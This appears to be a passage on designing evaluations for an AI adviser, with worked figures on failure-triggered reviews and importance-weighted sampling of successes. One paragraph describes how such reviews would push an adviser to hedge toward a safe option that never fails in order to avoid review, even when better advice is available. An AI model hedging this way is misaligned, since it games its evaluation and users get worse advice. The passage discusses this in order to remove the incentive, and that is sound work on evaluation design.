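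A developer can reduce both problems by separating forecasting from recommending. One model forecasts the result of every option, and each forecast is scored if the result becomes known, even if the person turned that option down. The person's own priorities then determine the recommendation. Some forecasts still can't be scored, such as those for a job the person declined.

### Reviewing advice after a bad result

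Carefully reviewing every piece of advice would take a lot of work, and failures are a natural place to look for mistakes. A developer could therefore use a bad result to decide which advice to review, without letting it affect the rating. The reviewer would see the conversation and the facts available at the time, but not the result or the reason for the review.

Reviewing only failures would miss much of the bad advice. Suppose an adviser recommends the good gamble to 500 people and the poor gamble to another 500, although all of them could have had the good one. The good gamble fails 150 times and the poor gamble 225 times. The developer reviews these 375 failures and finds 225 poor recommendations, but misses the other 275 because they turned out well. Poor advice makes up 60% of the reviewed cases but only 50% of all cases, so the developer would also overestimate how often the adviser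 gives poor advice.

It would also encourage hedging if reviewers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly condemn one in ten of the sound recommendations they review. The good gamble fails 30% of the time, so 3% of recommendations to take it would get an undeserved bad mark. The safe option never fails, so recommending it would never lead to a review, even when better advice was available.

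Both problems have the same remedy, which is to review a random sample of successes as well. If the developer reviews one success in five, that adds about 125 cases, of which about 55 will be poor recommendations. Each reviewed success should count five times, because it stands for four others that nobody reviewed:

weight of a reviewed case = 1 ÷ chance of being reviewed

The estimated number of poor recommendations is then 225 + (5 × 55) = 500, which is correct. By reviewing 500 of the 1,000 cases, the developer does half the work and gets an estimate that is correct on average, though with more random error than a complete review.

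In that mix, three cases out of four are failures. Reviewers who know this will suspect that the advice they are reading went wrong, and may look for faults because of that. The developer could review 60% of successes instead, so that failures make up only half of the cases. This would hide the results better, but it would take 750 reviews, and the reason for reviewing selectively was to do fewer.
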